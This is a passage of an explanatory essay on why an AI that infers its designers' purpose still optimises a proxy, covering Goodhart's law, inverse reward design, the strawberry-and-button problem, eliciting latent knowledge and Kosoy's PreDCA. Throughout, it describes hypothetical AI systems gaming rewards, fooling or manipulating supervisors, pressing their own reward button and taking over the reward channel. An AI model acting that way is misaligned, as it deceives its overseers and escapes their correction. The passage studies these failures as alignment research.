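# Why an AI built to infer and pursue its own intended purpose still pursues a proxy

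## An agent that works out what it was made for

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their builders want. Builders mostly convey what they want by scoring what the system does. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, a rule called the reward function gives each result a number, and training changes the system so that it earns higher numbers. A computer has to be able to evaluate that rule, and few human wishes can be written that way, so the builders write down something close. For example, the designers of a cleaning robot want a clean home, but they may well reward the robot for the weight of dust in its bin.

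One proposal for dealing with the difference is to have the agent work out what purpose its designers built and trained it for, and then pursue that purpose instead of the number. An agent that aims at what people meant has no reason to exploit what they wrote, but it still pursues a proxy, because it can act only on its own conclusion about the purpose. That conclusion is a better proxy than dust weight in many homes, but it is wrong in others.

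### The proposal and its appeal

An optimiser is any process or agent that selects among options by how well they score on some objective. For the cleaning robot, the optimiser is the designers together with their training process. They try many versions of the software and keep the ones that do well. Under the proposal, the robot first infers the purpose for which that optimiser selected it. It then adopts this inferred target as a hard-wired objective, meaning one that it pursues as final and that people cannot later correct.

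An agent can infer its intended purpose without adopting it. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, points out that people know natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. A machine could likewise understand its designers' intentions perfectly and carry on as before, so the designers must also build it to pursue what they intended. Soares sketches a "do what I mean" architecture, in which the system identifies part of its world model as a model of its operator, applies explicit rules to extract the operator's preferences, and changes its ratings of possible outcomes to match.

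The idea appeared earlier in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a long design study for a benevolent AI, which treats the machine's goals as hypotheses about something outside the machine. Such an AI cannot satisfy its goal by rewriting the memory slot that stores it, as it could if the goal were defined as whatever the slot contains. If a programmer makes a mistake when coding the intended goal, the AI should correct it, much as it would delete a stray "q" from the word "friendly". Yudkowsky left the goals open to revision, so his design has the AI infer its goals but doesn't hard-wire any of them.

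Much of the proposal's appeal comes from how badly things go when designers give a machine a fixed objective. Soares recalls Hibbard's (2001) suggestion to train a recogniser to detect human happiness from faces, voices and posture, then build a machine that brings about as much of it as possible. Such a machine would score highest by mass-producing cheap animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser. If the designers require real humans, the machine turns to drugs, and if they forbid drugs, it finds the nearest route still open, because it is still maximising the same count. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) mentions an example, credited to Russell and Norvig, of a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can collect even more. If the robot is forbidden to open its bin indoors, it can tip over a potted plant and collect the soil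 instead.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that a machine should treat a written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. For example, if the designer tested the reward only on grass and dirt, it gives no evidence about how the designer wants the machine to treat lava.

Any reward function that people write is a proxy, a measurable stand-in that agrees with the intended purpose in some situations and not in others. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth points out that proxies let people make decisions when the real value is too complicated to measure, and asks when maximising one does harm. In one of his examples, two goods, such as happiness and beauty, compete for limited resources, and the true value is their sum, which can reach about 6.6. An agent that maximises happiness alone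 ends up with a total of about 4.25. This destroys value if the agent started with 3 of each good, but adds a little if it started with 2 of each. Neth also gives a case in which the measured good counts double towards the true value and trades one for one against the other good, so maximising the proxy also maximises the true value. Inferring the purpose therefore helps most when things are already going fairly well and the agent optimises hard.

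### Purpose, reward function and inferred target

Discussions of the proposal easily confuse three things. The intended purpose is what the designers wanted the robot to achieve, whether or not they managed to write it down. Here, they wanted a home that its residents find clean, with their belongings where they left them. The reward function is the rule that scores the robot's behaviour, in this case by the grams of dust in the bin. The inferred target is what the robot concludes its intended purpose is. For example, after studying its reward function and the homes in which its designers tested it, the robot might conclude that they wanted as little loose dirt on the floor as possible.

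If this robot has a full bin and a clean floor, the reward function favours tipping the bin out and starting again. The inferred target rules that out, as the designers would want. But if there is a tray of play sand on the nursery floor, the reward function and the inferred target both favour removing the sand, which would dismay the designers.

The robot has no internal signal that distinguishes these cases. It can compute grams of dust and estimate loose dirt, but it cannot look up its intended purpose, which exists only in the designers' heads, perhaps incompletely.

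### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law now means, more broadly, that a measure stops tracking what it measured once someone optimises it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines this more exactly. *G* is the true goal and *M* is the proxy, and each assigns a number to every state of the world. The optimiser lacks the information to act on *G*, so it keeps only the states in which *M* reaches some threshold *c*. Raising *c* applies more pressure. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation makes the statistical relationship between *G* and *M* collapse, and the paper distinguishes four variants.

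Two of them arise from selection alone. In regressional Goodhart, choosing the option with the best proxy score also selects for errors that raise the score. If the designers compare a hundred versions of the robot's software using a slightly unreliable dust sensor, the top-scoring version is probably good, but sensor error probably raised its score too. If real performance and sensor error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a version that reads 20 grams above average has, on average, collected only 10 grams more than average. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this effect occurs with every inexact measure. In extremal Goodhart, very high proxy scores come from conditions unlike those in which the proxy tracked the goal. For example, a heavier bin means a cleaner carpet at ordinary suction, but at the highest suction the robot fills its bin with carpet fibers.

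The other two involve an agent acting on the world. In causal Goodhart, the optimiser raises the proxy through an action that doesn't advance the goal, as when the robot empties its bin onto the floor and vacuums up the same dust again. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals distorts the relationship between the proxy and the goal. If a landlord pays a cleaning firm for every kilogram its robots collect, the firm has a reason to scatter sand in the stairwell. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the cobra bounty of colonial India, where people supposedly bred snakes to claim the reward for dead ones.

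A blog post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, criticizes this division, objecting that "adversarial" covers too much to be useful and that "regressional" does not seem to be what the original law was about. The objection to "regressional" is mostly about naming, since a lucky winner leaves the house dirtier than expected whatever the error is called. The objection to "adversarial" is stronger, because the trick with the bin counts as causal if one regards the robot as its designers' instrument, and as adversarial if one regards it as an agent with its own goal. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same caveat about a teacher who alters test scores.

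When an agent pursues the purpose it has inferred, the inferred target takes the place of *M*. Bringing *M* closer to the purpose reduces regressional error, because the winning option then depends less on luck. It helps less reliably with extremal and causal failures, because a target can match the purpose in every home the designers tested and differ from it only in states that nobody reaches without optimising hard.

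### Two routes to such an agent

Designers can build the inference into the machine. They write the rules by which it infers a target from evidence about them, and they know where in the machine the target is and what evidence shaped it. Inverse reward design and Soares's architecture both work this way.

A model trained for something else can also end up trying to work out what it was made for, without anyone designing it to. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish a system's "purpose", which is what an optimiser selected it to do, from its "goal", which is what the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap has only a purpose, but a neural network that searches among plans has both, and the two can differ because training selects for the goal only through the behaviour it produces during training.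 Their example is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. After training, it may head for doors or for red things. For a trained network, "purpose" in this sense means the criterion used in training, which is closer to the reward function than to what the designers had in mind.

A system in training does better if it can predict what earns reward, so some systems may come to model the scoring rule itself. Hubinger and colleagues describe a system that models the training objective well enough to satisfy it, but does so as a means to some other end. Like Soares's contraceptive users, such a system has inferred the objective without adopting it. Researchers now look for a related pattern in language models called reward-seeking, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's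 outputs.

Designers who build in the inference can at least direct it at their intentions, whereas training directs it at whatever earns reward. When filling the bin and cleaning the home require different actions, filling the bin earns the reward, so a trained robot gains more from modelling the bin. The robot's target can also become fixed without anyone deciding to hard-wire it. Once training ends, as Hubinger and colleagues note, the model's actions no longer depend on the training objective, and whatever target it has picked up stays in place until someone retrains it.

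### Where error enters

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) divides alignment into two steps, learning a reward function that captures the user's intentions and training a system to optimise it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that, for general-purpose AI, error enters at both steps, because developers do not capture their intent accurately in the objective and training does not reliably implement the objective in the model. An agent that works out its own purpose adds a step between these two, in which it infers the purpose from a record. Error can then enter through the record, the inference, and the agent's pursuit of what it inferred.

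The record is whatever evidence the designers left of what they wanted, such as a reward function, a set of test homes, instructions and corrections. Dust weight carries no information about what they wanted done with play sand, and neither does the rest of the record if no test home contained any and nobody mentioned it.

Inference can go wrong even when people keep supplying evidence. In a dialogue by Yudkowsky, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it proposes to turn the universe into copies of him. When he protests that he meant its goal system to be different, the AI concludes that its real goal must be his satisfaction with the goal system, and offers to rewire his brain. An agent that acts while it is still inferring its purpose can also spoil its own evidence. Soares warns that a system whose ratings depend on its operator's preferences may favour actions that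 make those preferences easier to satisfy. For example, a household robot rated this way could score well by persuading the family to like dust.

Pursuing an inferred purpose adds error beyond any in the inference, because strong optimisation finds the places where a target is wrong. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, says that a powerful agent optimising a proxy will implicitly seek out outcomes that the proxy overrates. For example, two robots may infer from the same record that they were made to minimise loose dirt. The one that makes a modest effort vacuums the floor, while the one that uses every available means seals the windows, shuts out the dog and keeps the children from the nursery.

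## Deciding which purpose the agent should look for

Suppose the designers of the cleaning robot tell it to find out what they optimised it for and to pursue that. They wanted clean homes, so they rewarded the robot for collecting dust. In each test home, a scale under the bin weighed the dust, a computer logged the reading, and the designers kept the version of the software with the highest total. The robot runs its present software because the designers wanted clean homes, and also because that version had the highest total in the log. Both explanations are true, since each step caused the next.

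The robot therefore has at least four candidates for its purpose, and they call for different behaviour once it can do more than vacuum.

| Candidate purpose | For the cleaning robot | A way to satisfy it that would dismay the designers |
|---|---|---|
| The designers' wish | A home that its residents find clean | None, as far as the designers thought the wish through |
| The reward function | Grams of dust in the bin | Tip out the bin and vacuum up the same dust |
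| The judgement of the scorer | The reading on the scale | Put a brick in the bin |
| The recorded score | The number in the log | Edit the log |

The links can come in a different order, with the reward function after the human judgement. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a common arrangement that starts with the designer's preferences over outcomes, which the agent cannot observe. A person looks at pairs of recorded stretches of behaviour and chooses one from each pair. A neural network learns to predict those choices, and the designers derive a reward function from its predictions. The recordings have a maximum length, so nobody judges what happens after they end.

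Designers who say "do what we optimised you for" presumably mean the first link. They still have to convey that to the machine, and examples are a poor way to do it.

### The strawberry and the button

Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016) describes hypothetical designers who want an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. To teach it what a strawberry is, User1 places objects on the pedestal, and User2 presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry, which labels the object as a positive example. So a farm grows a strawberry, User1 carries it to the pedestal, and User2 sees it, decides what it is and presses the button. The designers want to indicate the strawberry itself, but they can do so only through User2's judgment and her button press.

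Several concepts sort the examples correctly, including "things that come from strawberry farms", "things that make User2 think she sees a strawberry" and "any chain of events that ends with the button going down". After training, an AI that has learned the concept about User2's beliefs can make a convincing plastic strawberry, and one that has learned the concept about the button can build a small robot that runs over and presses it. Adding a supervisor with an override button only lengthens the chain of events, because the AI can model and manipulate the supervisor too.

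Yudkowsky argues that the labels favour the button over the strawberry, even though the strawberry is the simplest of these ideas. Suppose User2 slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Nothing about strawberries or farms explains that label, and neither do User2's beliefs, since she never took the scarf for a strawberry. A hypothesis about what causes button presses can explain it, because it can include banana peels as well as strawberries. The button press, as the last link in the chain, therefore fits the labels at least as well as any earlier link, and better whenever something goes wrong in between.

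An illustration with invented numbers shows how large this advantage can get. User2 gives 1,000 labels, of which 10 are mistakes. One hypothesis holds that the labels mark strawberries, with a 1% chance of error each time. Its rival predicts every button press exactly, mistakes included, and so assigns the full record a probability of 1. The strawberry hypothesis assigns 0.99 to each of the 990 correct labels and 0.01 to each of the 10 mistakes. Multiplied together, these come to

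0.99⁹⁹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰ ≈ 2⁻⁸¹

which is a penalty of about 81 bits, where each bit halves the probability. Now suppose the AI prefers simple hypotheses, and halves a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra bit that it takes to write down. It will still prefer the strawberry only if that hypothesis is at least 81 bits shorter than its rival, which is about ten characters of text. With 10,000 labels and the same rate of mistakes, the strawberry hypothesis has to be about 808 bits shorter.

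A description of User2 and her surroundings surely needs more than ten characters. If it needs 10,000 bits more than a description of a strawberry, the AI will favour the strawberry until User2 has given about 124,000 labels. But a capable AI has probably already modelled the people around it for other reasons. It can refer to that model, so describing User2 may take very few extra bits.

The exact predictor is also an extreme case, because some mistakes depend on things the AI cannot observe, and no hypothesis predicts those in advance. If a model of User2 predicts five of the ten mistakes and treats the other five as noise, its advantage falls from 81 bits to about 35. Careful labelling also reduces the advantage. With one mistake in 1,000 labels, even an exact predictor gains only about 11 bits.

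If there are no mistakes, the strawberry hypothesis and its rival fit equally well, and the outcome depends on which one the learning process happens to favour. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind for an AI that answers questions. Their example is a weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can check an answer about temperature against the measurements. Nobody measured sunshine, so they cannot check an answer about it, and the reward cannot depend directly on whether the sun shone.

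Friedl and colleagues draw this as a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows showing what affects what and special nodes for the agent's decision and its reward. No arrow leads from the sunshine to the reward. The developers want an agent that reports its own best guess about the sunshine, but an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator would mark as correct earns the same reward in training. The theorem applies to any training strategy that is based only on behaviour and doesn't favour some agents over others when all of them would perform optimally however the environment changed. Such a strategy may produce the agent that simulates the evaluator, even if every evaluation during training was right. The developers therefore can't be certain of getting the agent they want, though the theorem doesn't establish how likely they are to get the other one. It also doesn't cover methods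 that examine what goes on inside the agent.

Designers may also discover the problem late. Yudkowsky points out that an AI might understand strawberries during development and User2's psychology only afterwards. Until then, its best hypothesis would be "strawberry", so it would behave as its designers hope and they would not detect the problem in tests.

### Why experiments favour the button

An agent that is unsure between two hypotheses would normally test a case where they predict different results. The AI might put a plastic strawberry on the pedestal and wait. User2 presses the button, which is evidence against "strawberry" and for "whatever User2 takes for a strawberry". The AI might then press the button itself while the pedestal is empty. The system records another positive example, which is evidence for "whatever presses the button".

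These experiments correctly show that the label depends on the button. But the designers set up the button to tell the AI what they meant, and an AI that presses it is sending itself its own message instead. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI clever enough to fool User2 cannot use real test cases to find out whether she minds being fooled.

Reward raises the same difficulty. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent whose makers send it a large reward when something about the world satisfies them, and leave it to work out what that was. The agent may conclude that what satisfied them was the sending of the reward, and the paper states that "no observation can refute that". Every reward the agent has received fits this conclusion, since its makers had to send each one. An agent that reaches this conclusion has a reason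 to take over sending the reward.

The chain also continues past the button. In Arbital's *Environmental goals*, the designers want an apricot on a plate and use a button to reward the AI when they see one. They intend putting a real apricot on the plate to be the only effective way for the AI to receive the reward signal. A sufficiently capable AI could also change how the button affects its sensory input, or take control of the reward channel itself.

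An agent can avoid some of this if it treats the labels as evidence about a wish, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed for reward functions. It can then dismiss the scarf as a mistake. But its designers have to specify which link in the chain is the wish, in terms a machine can apply, and providing more labels won't specify it.

### Holding the agent to an earlier link

One of several remedies Yudkowsky lists is conservatism, which means that the AI should achieve its goal in ways that closely resemble the positive examples. If User1 always bought the strawberry at a supermarket, the AI goes to the same supermarket and buys the same brand. This rules out the plastic strawberry and the robot with legs, but also most of what people would want a powerful AI for, since the AI can do little that nobody has shown it. "Closely resemble" also needs a definition, because a real strawberry from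 the shop next door and a plastic one from the usual supermarket both differ from the examples, and the AI has to know which difference matters.

Another remedy is for the AI to ask its designers which they meant when it notices that "strawberry" and "thing that people take for a strawberry" both fit. They would answer without hesitation. The AI has to ask in words, or describe an imagined case in enough detail to show how the object was made. If it asks by building a plastic strawberry and showing it to User2, she presses the button and the AI gets the wrong answer.

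A more technical remedy is to have the learning algorithm look for a direct relation between the object on the pedestal and the label, and forbid it from going through its model of User2 or of forces on the button. Yudkowsky thinks researchers could make a start on this with existing machine learning. He worries that the forbidden hypothesis would still predict the labels best, so the algorithm would tend to relearn it in some form the rule doesn't cover. For example, the AI might use only properties of the object, but ones so intricate that together they amount to a model of what User2 finds convincing. It would then classify any plastic strawberry that fools her as a "strawberry".

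He suggests some defences against that, such as rules that force everything the AI infers about User2 into one part of its model, or a limit on how complex the strawberry concept may become once the AI has learned it well. He doesn't think the problem is hopeless, and he proposes studying it with a simulated User2 who makes regular mistakes and an AI that can reach the labelling button. New ways to manipulate the button would appear only in the test phase, to imitate an AI that has become more capable since training.

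Later work gives a reason to doubt defences of this type. The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to make an AI report what it knows instead of predicting what a human would believe. Some entries penalised the AI for modelling the human. *ELK prize results* replies that the AI could contain a disguised model of the human. If simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating the AI's knowledge into human terms, a scrambled simulation can be too. The scrambled simulation can also do badly on any extra test of its ability to predict people, so a poor result wouldn't show that the AI has no model of the human. The center shows that such a network could avoid the penalty if simulation is that much easier, but not that training would produce one.

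### PreDCA

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who is developing a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, proposes to do without the labels. Under her protocol, PreDCA ("precursor detection, classification and assistance"), the AI looks for the agents that caused it to exist, infers what they want from their behavior, and helps them get it. The AI has no button to seize, because the protocol starts from those agents.

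The AI has to recognise its makers in a description of the whole universe that includes the AI itself as one object among others. Kosoy's tool for this builds on infra-Bayesianism, which she describes in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022) as a way to analyse learning when the true environment may not be among the learner's hypotheses. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, extends infra-Bayesianism to hypotheses that cover both the physical world and the outputs of programs.

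An AI with such hypotheses can work out which programs the universe is running. *PreDCA*, a blog post that summarises a talk by Kosoy, illustrates this with a program that tests whether a number is prime. Suppose the program returns "true" for some number. The AI considers whether the world would look different if the program had returned "false". If it would, something in the world is running the program. Kosoy treats people as programs too, so the AI can find them in the same way.

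An agent is a precursor of the AI if it could have behaved in a way that would have stopped the AI's code from ever running. The cleaning robot's precursors include the engineer who wrote its software, an investor who could have withheld funding, and a dog that could have chewed through a cable at the right moment. Agents that exist only because of something the AI did don't count, so the AI cannot create a more convenient precursor for itself.

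**Discarding suspect hypotheses.** The AI holds many hypotheses about the universe, and each has its own precursors. It discards any hypothesis in which some precursor is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. Kosoy and Appel explain the danger of keeping such hypotheses with two imaginary superintelligences. People have deployed Kappa on Earth, while Mu inhabits a hypothetical universe. Mu can simulate Kappa's surroundings and arrange for "I am in Mu's simulation" to be a simpler hypothesis than the truth. Kappa prefers simple hypotheses, so it becomes almost certain that it is in the simulation. Mu then chooses a moment to make the simulation depart from reality, in a way that leads Kappa to take some irreversible action in Mu's favour.

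Kosoy and Appel note that this works only if Kappa can predict Mu's motives in some detail, and the whole scenario is speculative. But it would be especially bad for an agent that serves its makers, because Mu is the maker in the simulated world. The agent could infer its maker's wishes correctly and still act against everyone on Earth.

The AI next classifies the remaining precursors. Kosoy suggests that it could use their intelligence, their apparent computing resources and a rough model of humans drawn from neuroscience. It should class the robot's engineer as human and benign, and the dog as irrelevant. If the AI is meant to help a particular user, it can also measure who is closest to it in the chain of causes. A person typing at its keyboard affects it and notices its output sooner than a person in the next room does.

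**Scoring what a program optimises.** To learn what a precursor wants, the AI needs a measure of how strongly a program optimises a given utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. With base-2 logarithms, the measure is

*g*(*H* | *U*) = −log₂ Pr[ *U*(*r*) ≥ *U*(*p*) ]

Here *H* is the program, *U* is the utility function, and *p* is the program's policy, its rule for what to do in every situation. *r* is a policy that the AI draws at random from some baseline mixture. If one random policy in 1,024 serves *U* at least as well as *p* does, then *g* is 10 bits. A high *g* means that a random policy would almost never serve *U* as well as *p* does.

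Everything scores highly on some utility function. A table, for example, scores highly on one that rewards being exactly that table. The protocol therefore subtracts *K*(*U*), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *U*, from *g*. The difference *g* − *K* measures how much of an agent the program is, and the probability that the program has utility function *U* is proportional to 2 raised to that difference.

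Suppose a woman is tidying a room, and that (using invented numbers) one random policy in 2³⁰⁰ would leave the room as tidy. If "a tidy room" takes 120 bits to write down, *g* − *K* is 180. The utility function "make exactly these movements" fits her behaviour even better, because only one random policy in 2⁹⁰⁰ matches it, but if it also takes 900 bits to write down, *g* − *K* is 0. The AI concludes that she wants a tidy room, with odds of 2¹⁸⁰ to 1. Some researchers doubt that behaviour can reveal a utility function at all, though Kosoy disagrees.

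**Helping.** Finally, the AI combines the utility functions of the humans it has found and acts on the result. It uses the utility function each person had before it started running. This largely answers Soares's worry, since the robot gains nothing by persuading the family to like dust.

### What PreDCA leaves open

Kosoy's main concern is that the definition of a precursor may have serious flaws. One arises when a hypothesis treats it as certain that the engineer writes the robot's software. The AI can't use that hypothesis to work out what would have happened if she had done something else, because the hypothesis doesn't include that possibility. The test therefore fails to identify the engineer as a precursor, even though she clearly is one. Kosoy suggests that the AI could use slightly vaguer versions of the same hypothesis, which leave the engineer's choice open. She also thinks that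 a hypothesis this definite might be so complex that the AI gives it little weight.

Her next concern is the classifier. She has no concrete plan for building one that is good enough, and says it will need knowledge from outside computer science. She also worries that the agent would stop deferring to its users once it was confident it had identified them.

The framework also had an odd restriction on what an agent can want, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. Under this principle, roughly, the more computations the universe runs, the better, so the destruction of everything is always the worst possible outcome. Many people think some fates are worse than death, and an AI that could represent only monotonic preferences would misrepresent what those people want. Kosoy has since reported a solution that seems satisfactory to her.

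She grants that the problem is tricky but thinks it is probably tractable. The universe was running certain programs before anyone switched the AI on, and some of those programs are agents with approximately well-defined utility functions. Nothing the AI does later changes that, even if it takes the humans apart. Because the AI considers the whole program rather than just the actions a person happened to take, it has more information to use when it meets a situation the person never faced.

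This is a good answer to the problem of the button, because an AI can change its evidence by tampering with its labels but can't change what its makers wanted last year, even by tampering with them. The answer depends on the AI identifying which programs the universe is running and what goals they have, and Kosoy has outlined a method for that. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), where a later version of the protocol appears as "Physicalist Superimitation", she describes it as still informal. An informal protocol can't be tested on a real maker, so nobody yet knows how often it would pick out the right maker.

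PreDCA also has the agent look for everything a person wants, rather than only what that person built it to do. A woman who designs a kettle wants it to boil water, but she also wants many other things, such as a promotion and a long life for her mother. A kettle that pursued its intended purpose would only boil water, while one using PreDCA would pursue all of her wishes together. That suits Kosoy's aim, which is an AI that can act on a large scale in line with its user's values, but it suits a cleaning robot much less. And if the classifier picks the wrong person, the AI pursues everything that person wants.

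### When the makers disagree

"The designers' wish" can stand for several people's different wishes. The engineer may want a quiet robot, the sales manager one that wears out after four years, and the buyer one that stays out of the bedroom. All three people are precursors, because each could have prevented this particular robot from running in this particular home.

If the AI looks for the person causally closest to it, it will probably find its operator, the buyer who switched it on. The engineer decided nearly everything about how the AI works, but by then she is several causal steps away. Asking what it was designed for would instead lead the AI back to the engineer.

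Kosoy's original outline allows for several users and combines their utility functions, but utilities have no natural unit. Suppose Ana and Ben share the robot. Compared with not using it, vacuuming at six in the morning is worth 9 to Ana and 1 to Ben, and vacuuming at noon is worth 4 to each. If the AI adds these numbers, the early time has the higher total, 10 to 8. But Ben would make all the same choices if every number on his scale were ten times as large, and then noon would have the higher total, 44 to 19. The AI has to put the two utility functions on a common scale before adding them, and Kosoy says only that it would do so "somehow".

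Kosoy also mentions a vote in which each hypothesis about the universe is weighted by its prior probability. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses Nash bargaining, which picks the plan with the largest product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. For Ana and Ben the products are 9 and 16, so noon wins, and it still wins by 160 to 90 after Ben's numbers grow tenfold. Kosoy applies the method to the users who appear in different hypotheses, with the AI's earlier choice of policy as the outcome if there is no agreement. Nash bargaining would also remove the problem of units for Ana and Ben. But it commits the AI to a view of fairness that Ana and Ben may not share, so whoever chose the rule has added something to the inferred target that did not come from them.

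The simplest form of the later protocol avoids the matter by assuming a single user, and Kosoy leaves groups as an exercise for the reader. The AI discards any hypothesis in which it finds several users or none. If two engineers share the terminal when they first switch the AI on, and both meet the test for a user, the AI discards the true hypothesis about its situation and keeps only false ones. The designers can prevent this by leaving one person alone in a room with the AI, roughly as Kosoy imagines, but they then have to agree on who that person is.

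### When nobody intended anything

Natural selection is the usual example of an optimiser that has no wishes, and an automated search that tries thousands of programs is another. Kosoy remarks that there is no canonical way to assign a utility function to a rock, but her measure handles rocks well enough. Any utility function on which a rock scores better than chance would be about as long as a description of what the rock does, so *g* − *K* stays near zero and the AI does not count the rock as an agent.

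A training process is harder to classify. It reduces error far better than a random procedure would, and the goal "make this error small" may have a short description, so the process could plausibly score as an agent. It is also a precursor, because the AI would be different if the process had gone differently. An AI using the formula alone might therefore conclude that one of its makers has the goal of a low recorded error, which is the problem in the last row of the table at the start. To avoid this, the classifier would have to reject the training process as irrelevant and identify the people who set it up.

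Sometimes nobody had a definite purpose in mind for the agent. A researcher might train an agent on an arbitrary score just to see what happens. PreDCA would find her own wishes, but they include no purpose for the agent beyond satisfying her curiosity. Under the later protocol, the AI discards any hypothesis in which it finds no user, even if that hypothesis is true, and acts on others in which somebody made it for a reason.

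An agent that looks for its purpose in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, as the criterion that training selected for, always finds one. The arbitrary score counts as its purpose even if nobody wanted it to be high. So a designer who wants the agent to find an answer in every case must have it look at the later links in the chain.

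## Inferring the purpose from a reward function

If designers want an agent to pursue their wish rather than a proxy for it, they have to give it a way to infer that wish from evidence. Inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence about the wish, is the clearest worked procedure for this.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the way people interpret speech. A listener who hears "Some of the apples are red" normally infers that others are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said "all". The robot similarly considers what reward function the designer could have written instead.

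### From a reward function to a posterior

The robot starts with the reward function the designer wrote, a list of others she could have written, and a model of the training world, including how a robot would behave there under each reward function. It also has a set of candidates for her true reward, each with a prior, which is the probability the robot gives it before looking at the evidence.

Each reward function here is a list of weights, one for each feature of a route, such as squares of dirt or squares of grass. The robot calculates a route's reward by counting each feature, multiplying each count by its weight and adding the results.

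The method makes one main assumption about the designer. The better a reward function makes the robot behave in the training world, by her true standards, the more likely she is to write it. As a formula, the probability that she writes the weights *p* when she truly wants *w* is

P(*p* | *w*) = exp( *β* *w* · *f*(*p*) ) / *Z*(*w*)

Here *f*(*p*) is the list of average feature counts for the routes the robot takes in the training world when it optimises *p*. Multiplying those counts by the weights in *w* gives the value of the routes to a designer who wants *w*. *β* measures her skill. If *β* is 0, she picks a reward function at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks the best one available.

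Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(*w* | *p*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp( *β* *w* · *f*(*p*) ) / *Z*(*w*)

The result is the posterior, the probabilities the robot assigns to the candidates after considering the evidence. The weights the designer wrote affect the posterior only through the routes they produce in training.

The normalising term *Z*(*w*) sums exp( *β* *w* · *f*(*q*) ) over every reward function *q* that the designer could have written. Without it, the robot would favour any candidate that gives high scores to everything. For example, a candidate that adds 100 points to every route raises the scores of the designer's choice and all her alternatives by the same amount, so dividing by *Z* cancels the bonus.

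This term also makes the method require a lot of computation. To find *f*(*q*), the robot has to solve a planning problem to work out which routes it would take under *q*. With four weights and ten possible values for each, there are 10,000 reward functions, each with its own planning problem. If the weights can take any value, the sum becomes an integral that the robot cannot compute exactly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. In the first, the robot draws a limited number of reward functions at random, plans for each one, and adds up only the terms for those functions and for the candidate it is evaluating. Including the candidate's term helped in practice.

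The second approximation replaces the sum over reward functions with a sum over all possible routes in the training world, raised to the power *β*. This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. The robot calculates how it would have behaved in training under the written reward, then treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it *β* times. A higher *β* represents more trust in the designer.

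### Planning for the worst case

The posterior gives the robot a spread of possible purposes, and it still has to choose a route. It could pick the one with the best average score over the candidates. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same as planning with a single averaged reward, so the robot would ignore the uncertainty it had just worked out. Their planner draws a set of candidates from the posterior and picks the route that does best under whichever candidate in the set is least favourable to it:

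best route = argmax over routes of ( min over sampled *w* of *w* · *φ*(route) )

where *φ*(route) is the list of feature counts for that route.

Suppose the true weight on a square of lava is either 0 or −10, and the robot gives each a prior probability of one half. The designer never thought about lava, so the reward function she wrote gives it a weight of 0. The training world contains no lava, so the value of a route there doesn't depend on which weight is true. Her choice of reward function is therefore equally likely under either weight, and the robot's posterior probability for each is still one half.

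The robot now meets a shortcut that crosses one square of lava. Under the literal reward, the shortcut scores 4 points more than the long way round. If lava really carries a 10-point penalty, the difference is 4 − 10 = −6. The average over the two candidate rewards is −1, and the worst case is −6. A robot that follows the literal reward crosses the lava, while one that uses either the average or the worst case goes round.

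Planning for the average score and planning for the worst case can also lead to different routes. If the shortcut saves 6 points, its average score is +1 and its worst case is −4, so only the cautious robot, which plans for the worst case, goes around.

Suppose the designer does think of lava and gives it a reward of −10 as a precaution, although the training world contains no lava. The penalty doesn't change the robot's routes in training, so the formula leaves the robot as unsure about lava as if she had written 0.

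Worst-case planning also depends on which outcome scores 0. In the example, the long way round scores 0 under both candidates. If the features instead gave the shortcut a score of 0 under both, the long way round would score −4 or +6. Its worst case would then be lower than the shortcut's, and the robot would cross the lava. The planner therefore needs a sensible reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several, including the robot's starting position and the average feature counts from training. The training counts worked best, perhaps because the test worlds were similar to the training worlds.

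"Inverse Reward Design" also compares choosing the least favourable candidate reward function once for the whole route with choosing it separately at each step. Choosing at each step is more pessimistic, because the robot can assume the worst about every square, using a different candidate each time. It was also much more reliable, because the robot works from a small sample of candidates, which is more likely to include one that penalises lava than one that penalises every dangerous terrain at once.

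The researchers picked the planner in a preliminary comparison that used the same kinds of features as some of their main tests, so the main results may slightly overstate how well it performs. Similarly, the top-scoring version of the cleaning robot's software probably got its score partly through sensor error.

### Tests in Lavaland

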